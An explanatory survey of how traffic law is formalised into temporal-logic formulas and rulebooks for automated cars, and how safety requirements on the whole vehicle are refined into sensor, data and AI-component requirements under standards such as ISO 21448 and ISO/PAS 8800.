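After deciding what a traffic rule requires, a developer must check whether the car obeys it. A legal expert can judge a few recorded drives, but not every run of a large simulation campaign, so researchers rewrite traffic rules as formulas that a program can check against any recorded or planned drive.

### From legal text to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), of the Technical University of Munich, describe four steps for turning a traffic rule into a logical formula. They extract the rule from statutes, court decisions and legal advice, and restate it in precise ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. They define each term the rule needs, such as "in the same lane", as a statement about positions and speeds that is true or false at any moment. Finally,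 they combine these statements into the formula.

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues call joining terms into a logical rule "codification" and defining those terms "concretisation". They found concretisation harder. The rule "if overtaking, then keep a safe distance" is easy to write, but someone has to define when overtaking begins and how many metres are safe.

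The rule that a driver must stop before crossing a line depends on the order of events, which ordinary logic cannot directly express with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other moments in the drive.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ("globally") | True now and at every later moment |
| F ("future") | True at some moment from now on |
| X ("next") | True at the next recorded moment |
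| O ("once") | True at some earlier moment |

Linear temporal logic, the simplest version, describes only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds durations, so G[0,3] means "throughout the next three seconds". Signal temporal logic also includes durations and works directly with measured quantities such as speed.

In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff formalise the German stop sign. Without its exception for junctions with working traffic lights, their rule is

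G( crossing the line at a stop sign → O( G[0,3]( line just ahead and standing still ) ) ).

Whenever the car crosses the line, it must earlier have stood still just before the line for three seconds. "Standing still" means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s, and "just before" means less than one metre away. A car that waits for three seconds 1.5 metres short of the line and then drives on violates this formula, though a police officer would be unlikely to object.

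### By how much a car keeps or breaks a rule

In a yes-or-no check, a truck driving at 81 km/h where the limit is 80 fails in the same way as one driving at 120. A robustness score also measures how far a vehicle is from the limit of the rule, with positive values if it keeps the rule and negative values if it breaks it. The idea comes from work by Fainekos and Pappas and by Donzé and Maler, which *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) cites.

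The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- For a comparison such as "the gap is longer than the required gap", the score is the difference between the two.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- G takes the lowest score over time, and F takes the highest.

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the higher of the two scores for "not A" and "B".

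German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. For the motorway version of this rule, Maierhofer and colleagues use a safe-distance formula of the same family as RSS. With their parameters, the required gap in metres is

d = v² / (2 × 10) − v_p² / (2 × 10.5) + 0.3 v,

where v is the car's own speed and v_p the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in m/s. The formula assumes that the car reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s².

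In the following invented drive, the vehicle ahead slows down and the automated car responds slightly late.

| Time | Own speed | Speed ahead | Gap | Required gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 20.0 m | 11.1 m | +8.9 m |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 28 m/s | 19.0 m | 16.7 m | +2.3 m |
| 2 s | 29 m/s | 26 m/s | 16.5 m | 18.6 m | −2.1 m |
| 3 s | 27 m/s | 26 m/s | 14.5 m | 12.4 m | +2.1 m |
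| 4 s | 25 m/s | 26 m/s | 14.5 m | 6.6 m | +7.9 m |

The rule must hold throughout the drive, so the overall score is the lowest score during the drive, −2.1 metres. The average, +3.8 metres, would have hidden the violation.

The full rule has an exception for cut-ins, which gives the car three seconds to restore the distance. If the vehicle ahead had started to cut in at 0 seconds, only the last row would count and the same drive would score +7.9 metres.

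Engineers can use the score to find weak spots before anything goes wrong. If a car passes 1,000 simulated tests, they can start with the lowest-scoring runs and vary those scenarios until the score turns negative.

Scores for different rules are hard to combine because they can be in different units. If the speed limit in the example were 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the car would also be 2.2 m/s too fast at the start. Taking the lower of the speed score (−2.2 m/s) and the distance score (−2.1 m) would make speeding the worse violation, but the size of the gap depends on the units. In km/h, the speed score would be −8. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts violations of every rule on a scale from 0 to 1, first at one moment, then over the whole drive, and finally over all the cases to which the rule applied, such as each pedestrian the car passed. Someone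 still has to decide how much extra speed is as bad as a given shortfall in distance.

### Which rules researchers have formalised, and how often people break them

Rizaldi and colleagues formalised part of the German law on overtaking. They wrote the definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their test for a safe distance is correct for every combination of speeds and braking rates in their model. The proof shows that the test correctly implements their definition of a safe distance, but it can't show that the definition matches the law.

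Rizaldi and colleagues tested the traffic-rule formulas on one overtaking manoeuvre produced by a planning program for automated cars. The manoeuvre met every rule except the duty to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". The formula for that rule required the car to start merging exactly when the distance became safe, and the planned car merged later. The car passed when the researchers changed the rule to "merge only when it is safe", but a car that never returned to the right would also pass this weaker rule. The researchers suggest that a logic with durations could allow a fixed delay, though someone would have to choose the delay.

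In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalised rules for dual carriageways and tested them on a public dataset. Maierhofer and colleagues provide the clearest figures on human drivers. In their motorway study, they checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
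|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Don't impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Don't stop; don't turn round or reverse; leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% each |
| All of these | 36.56% |

Almost two-thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule, even though each recording lasted only several seconds. Few vehicles broke more than one. If none had, 34.7% would have obeyed every rule, which is close to the actual figure. Most of the vehicles that followed too closely were therefore not speeding, perhaps because the vehicle in front limited their speed.

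The distance rule was also lenient. It required a gap of only 11 metres between two cars travelling at 30 m/s, compared with 60 or 103 metres under the RSS parameters discussed earlier. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which may suit a computer but is too short for a human. Even more of these drivers would have failed if the rule had used a realistic human reaction time.

The perfect scores in the table show little about the drivers, because the relevant situations never arose. For example, no vehicle in the recordings stopped or reversed. An "if … then" formula counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that never encounters congestion is counted as following a rule about congestion.

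The same effect makes the results for junctions hard to interpret. Maierhofer and colleagues formalised five rules, on stop signs, traffic lights, right of way for traffic from the right, priority signs and left turns. They tested the rules partly on drone recordings of two German junctions with priority signs. Almost all drivers followed the rules on priority and left turns, and about 90% of vehicles followed the stop-sign rule. But most vehicles never passed the stop sign, so the failure rate among those that did must have been well above 10%. Many drivers rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it. About 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but these were simulated vehicles that behaved randomly, and most of those that broke the rule had only stopped slightly too late.

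These five rules do not cover pedestrians, cyclists, hidden areas or signals from police officers, so they do not apply to the pedestrian crossing used as an example so far.

Salem and colleagues also count Westhofen and colleagues among those who translate German traffic law directly into logic. Westhofen and colleagues tried to cover a whole road type, the motorway. They worked with a carmaker and a law firm, found more than 160 relevant provisions, and turned 111 of them into formal rules. Most of the others only define terms. The rules needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these could not be fully formalised, but they appear in so many rules that only 62% of the 111 were complete. The team tested 26 rules in simulation but did not measure how often human drivers break them.

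One way to handle vague terms is to write each rule twice, with one version to detect clear compliance and another to detect clear violation. For example, the law on following distance applies only "generally", and the exceptions include cars moving off after waiting in traffic. A simplified version of this rule counts a short gap as a clear violation only above 10 m/s. A car that leaves a short gap at 8 m/s then gets neither verdict, and a lawyer has to decide.

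### Rulebooks and the least bad option

Formulas for single rules don't specify what the car should do when every available manoeuvre breaks a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy addressed this problem in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the number can be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For a collision with a person, it can be the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

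The choice of measure matters most once the car can no longer comply. If a speed rule is scored only as met or broken, a car that has exceeded the limit can't improve its score by slowing down.

The rulebook also sets priorities. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule may outrank another, two rules may rank equally, or their order may be unspecified. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less severely. When all the rules form a single ranking, the car compares its options on the top rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie.

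Suppose an automated car meets an obstacle on a two-way street with a solid centre line, and its developer has ranked five rules in this order:

1. Avoid collisions.
2. Keep 1.5 metres away from people.
3. Don't stay blocked.
4. Don't cross a solid line.
5. Keep 1 metre away from stopped vehicles.

The car can stay behind the obstacle, pass it at 0.5 metres while staying within the lane, or pass it at 1.5 metres with one metre of the car over the line. The table shows what each option would violate.

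| Option | Stopped van | Slow cyclist | Slow cyclist and an oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Rule 3 | Rule 3 | Rule 3 |
| Pass within the lane | Rule 5, by 0.5 m | Rule 2, by 1 m | Rule 2, by 1 m |
| Cross the line | Rule 4, by 1 m | Rule 4, by 1 m | Rules 1 and 4 |
| Least bad option | Pass within the lane | Cross the line | Stay behind |

If the developer swapped rules 4 and 5, the car would cross the line for the van as well. Censi and colleagues demonstrated a similar swap in the planning software of a research car. The planned path round a stationary vehicle crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and stayed inside it when lane keeping ranked higher.

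They also prove that adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new lowest-ranked rule never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. A government could therefore fix the most important priorities and leave the rest open for manufacturers to settle.

Few people would dispute ranking human life above the traffic code, and the German book *Autonomes Fahren* calls this reasonable. The order of the lower rules can have uncomfortable results. In another simulation by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't avoid both. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to brake. If collisions that would be its fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the other vehicle, which is driving against the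 traffic, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say that regulators, not engineers, should make such choices, after public debate.

A strict ranking also lets a tiny violation of a higher rule outweigh any violation of a lower one. If crossing the line left the cyclist 1.45 metres of clearance instead of 1.5, the car would stay behind for as long as the cyclist was there, accepting any delay under rule 3 to avoid a five-centimetre shortfall under rule 2. Developers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their scores, but then they have to decide how many seconds of delay should count the same as a centimetre of clearance.

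Salem and colleagues doubt that one rulebook can suit every situation. Later researchers proposed rulebooks that change with the situation, but Salem and colleagues reply that developers then also have to document how the car selects a rulebook. Another concern is the number of rules needed. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

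### Translation by language models

Writing hundreds of formulas by hand is slow, and the law keeps changing, so researchers have tried using large language models to translate traffic rules into formulas. TR2MTL, an early human-in-the-loop system, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

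Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested the translation of legal rules into code without human help in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. They took 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line, and asked GPT-4.1 to express them in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their prompt told the model to identify who may or may not do what, describe the road scene each rule assumes, write the code, and explain it.

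| Method | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four-stage prompt | 15 of 20 | 25% |
| Ordinary text with 19 examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Simplified legal English with 19 examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |

A difference of three rules could easily be due to chance. With only 20 rules, the best method's true error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

One of their examples also shows that a translation can look correct and still leave open what counts as a violation. The rule forbids drivers to cross a solid line into the oncoming lane to overtake. In the Prolog version, the prohibition applies if the other vehicle is "driving on" the same lane. The car in the previous example therefore breaks the rule only if "driving on" is defined to include a stopped van.

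In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier step of identifying which situations a legal provision applies to. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions, each with expert labels drawn from 227 categories such as "T-intersection". They then had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, assign the labels.

| Method | Correct labels it found | Assigned labels that were wrong |
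|---|---|---|
| Model without training for the task | 95.6% | 80.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 39.0% | 12.7% |
| Model with a trained marker for each category | 95.3% | 23.7% |

The untrained model tended to assign labels that usually occur together, for example adding "intersection" to a provision that mentioned traffic lights but not intersections. The markers corrected most of these errors, but almost a quarter of the assigned labels were still wrong. A car that relied on these labels would rarely miss a rule but would often apply an irrelevant one, for example by slowing for a restriction that did not exist.

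Jian and colleagues also had the model write driving requirements for combinations of conditions found in 5,897 recorded scenarios. They report improvements of 36.9% for things the car must do and 38.2% for things it must not do. They scored the model's text by how closely its wording and meaning matched an expert's version. A text can score well on such measures despite a legally decisive error, since "drive at 40 km/h" and "drive at 60 km/h" share three of their four words.

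Both studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so current models would probably have lower error rates. A developer would still need to measure the error rate for the specific model, country and type of rule. Even a 2% error rate would mean two or three wrong formulas in a set of 111, and the developer would have to check them all to find the wrong ones.

### Do the thresholds hide legal judgements?

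Every formula so far contains numbers that the legislature did not set. In the motorway rules, a car impedes traffic only if it drives at least 54 km/h slower than it could, and braking counts as abrupt from 2 m/s². At a junction, a car endangers another if, for instance, it makes a vehicle within 15 metres brake at 1 m/s² or more.

A small change in such a number can change whether the same driving passes. In the table above, the car fell short of the required distance by 2.1 metres with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With 0.2 seconds, it would pass with 0.8 metres to spare. With 0.75 seconds, the value in the Fuzzy Safety Model, it would break the rule in every row and score −15.1 metres.

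Salem and colleagues' earlier objection that formulas do not record the reasoning behind them is fair for a bare list of formulas. It applies less to the work in Munich, where Maierhofer and colleagues print the legal sources beside each rule, explain the rule in ordinary language and list the parameters in a table. However, the table does not give a reason for each value, and a court decision that supports the rule on braking does not necessarily support the value of 2 m/s².

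Maierhofer and colleagues also defend making traffic rules precise. They argue that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records the scene and can measure distances exactly. Better measurements solve the problem of evidence, but they don't determine whether a driver who makes someone else brake gently has endangered them.

An examiner who watches the drive also applies a threshold, but without stating it. When the threshold is written down, a lawyer can dispute it and an engineer can recalculate the result with another value. Developers should therefore report scores for a range of plausible thresholds. If a car passes with every reaction time from 0.2 to 1 second, the choice of value within that range doesn't affect the verdict. If the verdict changes within the range, as it does here, the choice of threshold is a question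 for a lawyer.

### When lawful driving is unsafe

The three-second exception for cut-ins makes sense as law, because a driver can't be blamed for a gap that someone else closed. But in case B of the earlier cut-in example, the cars are 1.8 seconds from a collision when the other vehicle reaches the line. An automated car that did nothing would hit it more than a second before the distance rule applied again. The crash would not count as a violation of that rule, although both driver models in Regulation 157 would have prevented it.

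Defenders of formalised rules can answer that no rule should be used alone, and that traffic law also contains a general duty not to harm others. That duty is among the hardest to formalise, so in practice evaluators need a separate test for collisions, such as comparison with a reference driver, as well as a check on traffic rules. A rulebook can include both, with the collision rule given the highest priority.

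Most of the drivers in the motorway recordings broke a rule without incident, so a violation is weak evidence of danger in a particular case. Human violation rates can't serve as a pass mark for automated cars, because the law requires everyone to comply, and a car that sped as often as people do would break it.

A score is only as accurate as the data behind it. Suppose the car's sensors measured the speed of the vehicle ahead at 2 seconds as 26 m/s when it was really 27. With the correct speed, the required gap would be 2.5 metres shorter and the score in that row would rise from −2.1 to +0.5 metres, so the car would have kept the rule. An evaluator who knows the size of the sensor errors can treat a score as undecided if those errors could change its sign.

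If the data are good and the parties accept the thresholds, a positive score proves that the car obeyed the formalised rule on that drive. Predicting compliance on future drives requires counting only the occasions when the rule applied. A car that completes 10,000 simulated journeys without breaking the stop-sign rule may have encountered a stop sign on only 300 of them. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per stop sign.

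## How do requirements on the whole car reach its components?

"Stop for a pedestrian who is about to use the crossing" is a requirement on the whole car, but different teams build the camera, the planning software and the brakes. Engineers therefore break it down into requirements that each team can meet and test on its own, such as a distance, a delay or an error rate. They call this step refinement. If they get it wrong, the car can still hit the pedestrian even when every team has met its own requirement.

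### From speed to detection range

The car has to detect the pedestrian at least as far away as the distance it needs to stop. For a stationary obstacle, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate that distance as

d = v² / (2a) + v T + e,

where v is the speed, a the deceleration, T the delay before braking and e a margin for errors in controlling the car. The position the car measures for the pedestrian may also be wrong, which calls for a second margin. The table allows one metre for each.

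| Speed | Delay | Braking | Detection range needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² (dry road) | 22.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.0 s | 7 m/s² | 29.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 28.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² (gentle) | 41.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 11.1 m |

The requirement on each component depends on the other components. The car travels another seven metres during an extra half-second of delay, so a car with a slower computer needs a longer-range sensor. Part of the delay is deliberate, because the software filters out brief, inconsistent readings to avoid braking for things that aren't there. A stricter limit on needless braking can therefore increase the detection range the car needs.

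This is harder when different companies supply the parts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of October 2026 considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as they do with tyres and lighting. The obstacles it listed included the difficulty of splitting the requirements and the possibility that information would be withheld. A system that detects pedestrians at 23 metres would be adequate at 50 km/h in a car that brakes at 7 m/s², but not in a van that brakes at only 5 m/s².

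Sometimes no component can meet the requirement. If a parked van hides the kerb until the car is ten metres away, a better camera won't help. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 27 km/h or less. The developers then have to change the behaviour specification to require a lower speed where something blocks the view.

### From a risk limit to a missed-detection rate

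The next requirement limits how often the car may fail to detect someone within that range. Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities to get the rate of injuries from a scenario: how often the scenario occurs, how likely the car is to fail in it, how likely a failure is to cause a collision, and how likely a collision is to cause an injury. Developers can start from a tolerable injury rate and solve for the probability of failure.

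Suppose the acceptance criterion for the whole car leaves this scenario a budget of one serious injury per 100 million hours. The car has to stop for a pedestrian twice an hour. One failure in ten leads to a collision, since most pedestrians notice the car and wait, and half of the collisions cause a serious injury. The permitted probability of failure is then

10⁻⁸ / (2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in ten million encounters. If the developers reserve half of this for the planning software, the brakes and everything else, the sensing system may miss one pedestrian in 20 million. To show that at 95% confidence, a team would need 60 million encounters without a miss, or 30 million hours of driving.

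A miss here means failing to detect the pedestrian in time to stop, not overlooking them in one image. A detector's errors tend to occur together, because successive images show the same dark coat against the same hedge. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian in 5% of images, five failures in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the one in three million sequences we would expect if the errors were independent.

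Redundancy makes the target look attainable. Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. If each sensor misses a pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, the system misses with probability 3p² − 2p³. The system can then meet the target of one miss in 20 million if each sensor misses no more than about one pedestrian in 7,700, a rate that a team could check with about 23,000 error-free encounters.

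This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The test encounters resemble those the car will meet in use, and the car meets them at the assumed rate.
- The chance that a pedestrian avoids the collision does not depend on why the car failed. A small child may be both harder to detect and less likely to step back.
- The part that counts the votes always works.
- The three sensors miss pedestrians independently of each other.

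It matters most that the sensors fail independently. Suppose dense spray affects one encounter in 1,000 and makes each sensor miss one pedestrian in ten. This adds only one miss in 10,000 to each sensor's average, so all three could still meet the limit of one in 7,700. But in spray, at least two of them would fail together in 2.8% of encounters, so the system would miss about one pedestrian in 36,000, or 560 times the permitted rate.

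### BMW's answer to a gap in ISO 21448

Werling and colleagues, from BMW, the Technical University of Munich and two engineering firms, describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They object that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a risk criterion for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for its components but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". The standard mentions the statistical methods they consider essential, but doesn't go into detail.

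The criticism is fair of the formula in the standard's annex, which converts a rate of harm into a rate of hazardous behaviour by the whole car but not into a failure rate for the camera. Werling and colleagues explain why this causes little trouble up to Level 2. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limit on steering force prevents violent errors, and the driver corrects mild ones. The manufacturer can then tolerate, say, one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and test for that on the road. At Level 3 no driver is watching, so the sensors have to be far more reliable.

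Their own method runs as follows:

1. List the hazardous scenarios and give each a share of the total risk budget, which must be below the risk of human driving.
2. For each scenario, accept the risk, change the product or write a safety requirement.
3. Design redundant components, and define a variable for each remaining uncertainty, such as the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle.
4. Find out by experiment which conditions affect these variables, especially conditions that affect several sensors at once.
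5. Simulate the scenario many thousands of times, drawing the conditions and errors from measured distributions.
6. If the risk is too high, trace it to its sources, change the design and repeat.

One example given for the second step is a tree falling just in front of the car, which is rare enough to accept. In another, automatic lane changes would require an unrealistically low failure rate, so the developers drop the feature.

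The main example is a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the automated car's path. The car meets this once in 50 hours, always crashes if it doesn't react, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the limit is one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most one of every two million encounters. Nobody can stage the scenario millions of times, so the developers use three sensors and a two-out-of-three vote.

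The figures are illustrative, but they can test the method. In 1,000 trials, the three sensors miss the obstacle zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) / (trials + 2), so even a sensor with no misses gets a failure rate above zero. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails once in about 91,000 encounters. A test of the complete system would need roughly 100 times as many trials to support the same estimate.

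That is a large saving, but the failure rate is still 22 times the limit. The blocked-lane example hides this because it misprints the three miss rates as ten times smaller than they are. The vote would fail once in nine million encounters at the printed rates, and the design would pass. With the correct rates, the team would need about 2,450 trials in which no sensor missed the obstacle.

The trials also can't establish independence. If a shared cause made two sensors fail together once in 1,000 encounters, 1,000 trials would still have a 37% chance of showing no joint failure. Werling and colleagues note that radar and laser scanners can both struggle to tell a stationary object from its background, and that rain reduces both the detection range and the grip available for braking. They use different types of sensor, train each on separate data and include shared conditions in the simulation.

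The simulation can include only the conditions that the experiments reveal. In an example with artificial data generated from a formula, three of four candidate conditions affected the detection distance. Varying one condition at a time revealed only two of the three in 100 runs. Varying all four in combination revealed the third, the angle of the obstacle, in 96 runs and showed that its effect depended on the car's speed.

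When the developers simulated the blocked lane 100,000 times, they estimated about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, compared with a budget of 0.15 for all scenarios together. High speed was the main cause because it was associated with late detection as well as longer braking distances. The developers rejected lowering the top speed because that would have made the system less useful, and they rejected reducing the filtering because that would have caused more needless braking. Instead, they used the analysis of sensor errors to set a new rule for the whole car, which limits how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

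BMW obtained approval for a system developed this way, so the method is feasible. The accuracy of its risk estimates is harder to judge, because Werling and colleagues report that monitoring shows the system performing within expected norms but give no figures. Their probabilities cover performance limits but not software faults, which they control through the development process because no statistical method for software reliability is widely accepted. They also know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazards.

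### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of learned components

The camera's pedestrian detector will almost certainly be a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts of a car that use AI, mainly machine learning. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

ISO concedes in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The document therefore concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project. Werling and colleagues object that the document assumes someone has already turned the vehicle-level criterion into target error rates for the AI component, the step they find vague in ISO 21448.

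According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, developers derive a component's safety requirements from its function, the safety requirements allocated to it, the range of inputs it will receive, desired properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that developers may have to adjust the requirements if the AI system can't meet them. For instance, if the detector reaches only 18 metres, the car has to approach crossings more slowly.

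Developers have to link each safety requirement to requirements on the dataset, in both directions. A requirement to detect people at 22.7 metres at dusk means the data must contain enough people at that distance and in that light. Even a large dataset can have few examples of some combinations of features. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, one in 20 appears at dusk and one in ten is partly hidden by a van. If these features are independent, a set of 100,000 pedestrians will contain about five who combine all three.

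The developer has to explain, in an assurance argument, why the test results, the data and the design together support the claim that the component is safe enough. ISO's contents list includes sections on combining numerical targets with qualitative arguments and on re-evaluating the assurance argument while the car is in use.

In the 2026 framework paper, engineers at Qualcomm apply the derivation to a component that checks whether the car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The illustrative requirements include at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires the component to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road at that rate, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours, and the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other limit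 allows only one.

The vehicle-level target in the same example is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the car meets the target only if at most one false classification in 1,000 causes such an event. The engineers propose to measure the resulting risk and tighten the thresholds until it meets the target. This may work, though it means the original thresholds were guesses.

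Requirements on data are also hard to apply to a model that the carmaker bought ready-made. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and distinguishes "upstream" assurance, which involves the model's provider, from "downstream" assurance in the vehicle. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models, and singles out value alignment and response delays as pressing problems. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during each tenth of a second of delay.

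### Why a list of properties can't define a pedestrian

"Detect pedestrians" is harder to specify than braking at 7 m/s². A description such as "an upright figure between 0.8 and 2.1 metres tall, with two legs, moving at walking pace" leaves out a wheelchair user, someone kneeling to tie a shoe and a person whose legs are hidden by a pram. If the developers widen the description by removing legs and movement, it also covers objects such as postboxes.

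Machine learning replaces the list with labelled examples, which become part of the specification. The instructions for the people who label the images then cover some of the decisions, such as whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and how to label a person reflected in a shop window. A gap in these instructions is a specification insufficiency, but a reviewer who reads only the written requirements won't find it.

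Even with an agreed definition of a pedestrian, a requirement to detect pedestrians has to include a permitted error rate. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. They argue that no current perception system can always meet it, and that intensive testing will always find violations. The permitted error rate applies only to a particular mix of people and conditions.

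A detector can have a low overall error rate and still perform badly for a small group of road users. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector could miss one wheelchair user in 20 and still miss only one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. To meet the condition in ISO 21448 about specific road users, the developer therefore needs separate limits for different groups, but the list of groups can be incomplete.

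Developers can avoid part of the problem with a simpler requirement, such as stopping for any solid object in the car's path. This covers the wheelchair without anyone having to define "person". It doesn't help with a pedestrian who is still on the pavement, because the car has to recognise a person there before it can judge whether they want to cross.

### When one model does all the driving

To refine a requirement on the whole car, engineers need points inside the system where narrower requirements can apply. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that fixed interfaces between software modules let engineers assure each module independently, provided it meets its specification. In an end-to-end system, one AI model performs the entire driving task, from perception to decisions. Such a model need not produce a list of pedestrians, so a requirement to detect them at 22.7 metres may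 have no output to apply to, and the test team can then see only whether the car slows down in time.

Japan raised the issue in October 2026 in the UN working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper says that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, because they rely less on detailed maps. Japan is also concerned that it is difficult to see how the model decides, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident. It proposes that the group first identify the main issues, then discuss them, including possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally consider amending the UN rules.

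The proposal sets out a procedure and contains no requirements yet. It may also be hard to reconcile with the mandate for the next phase of the group's work, which requires new rules to be "performance based and technology neutral". A rule that applies to every system, such as a duty to explain the cause of a serious failure, could avoid this problem, even if it would be hardest to meet for end-to-end systems.

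Three weeks later the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to the UN's group on AI. Authorities would check how a manufacturer handles data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, alongside its existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The stated advantages are that regulators would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update.

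This proposal would suit end-to-end systems, because an auditor can examine how a company collects data even if nobody can interpret the model. But a well-run process can still produce a model that fails to detect children at dusk. Letting companies update the model without a new approval is the riskier part of the proposal, since retraining can change the car's behaviour in situations where the developers did not mean to change it. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for re-approval of a modified AI system before it returns to use. The two approaches are compatible if the company approves each update itself and the authority checks that it does so properly.

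Engineers can also surround the model with components that do have specifications. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI component's behaviour against formal specifications while the component runs and logs the verdicts. The proposal covers AI components in general, so it does not show that a monitor can catch an end-to-end driver's errors.

In BMW's Level 3 system, one channel combines all the sensors and plans a comfortable drive, while separate checks, each based on a single type of sensor, calculate whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If two or more checks find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. An end-to-end model could in principle replace the first channel, and the developers could write and test requirements for the checks as before. However, BMW's experience comes from slow motorway traffic, and its planner is not an end-to-end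 model.

A checker also has to detect the pedestrian. Suppose the model fails in one encounter in 10,000 and the checker in one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in ten million encounters, which is the limit for the crossing. But if the checker misses one in ten of the pedestrians the model fails on, because they are hard for both to detect, both will fail together once in 100,000 encounters. A check on safe distances would also not make the car give way to someone waiting at the kerb.

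### Is it enough to evaluate the whole vehicle?

Those who think so can point out that what the car does is what harms a pedestrian, whatever happens inside it. Examiners license human drivers without examining how their brains work. Requirements on components can also mislead, as in the spray example, where three sensors passed but the system failed. A test of the whole car includes every interaction between its parts, and regulators can apply the same test to any design.

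The main argument against this is the amount of test driving it needs, which Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap". In the crossing example, knowledge of the sensors reduced the test from 60 million encounters to 23,000, if the sensors failed independently. A developer whose model has no separate channels can't reduce the test this way.

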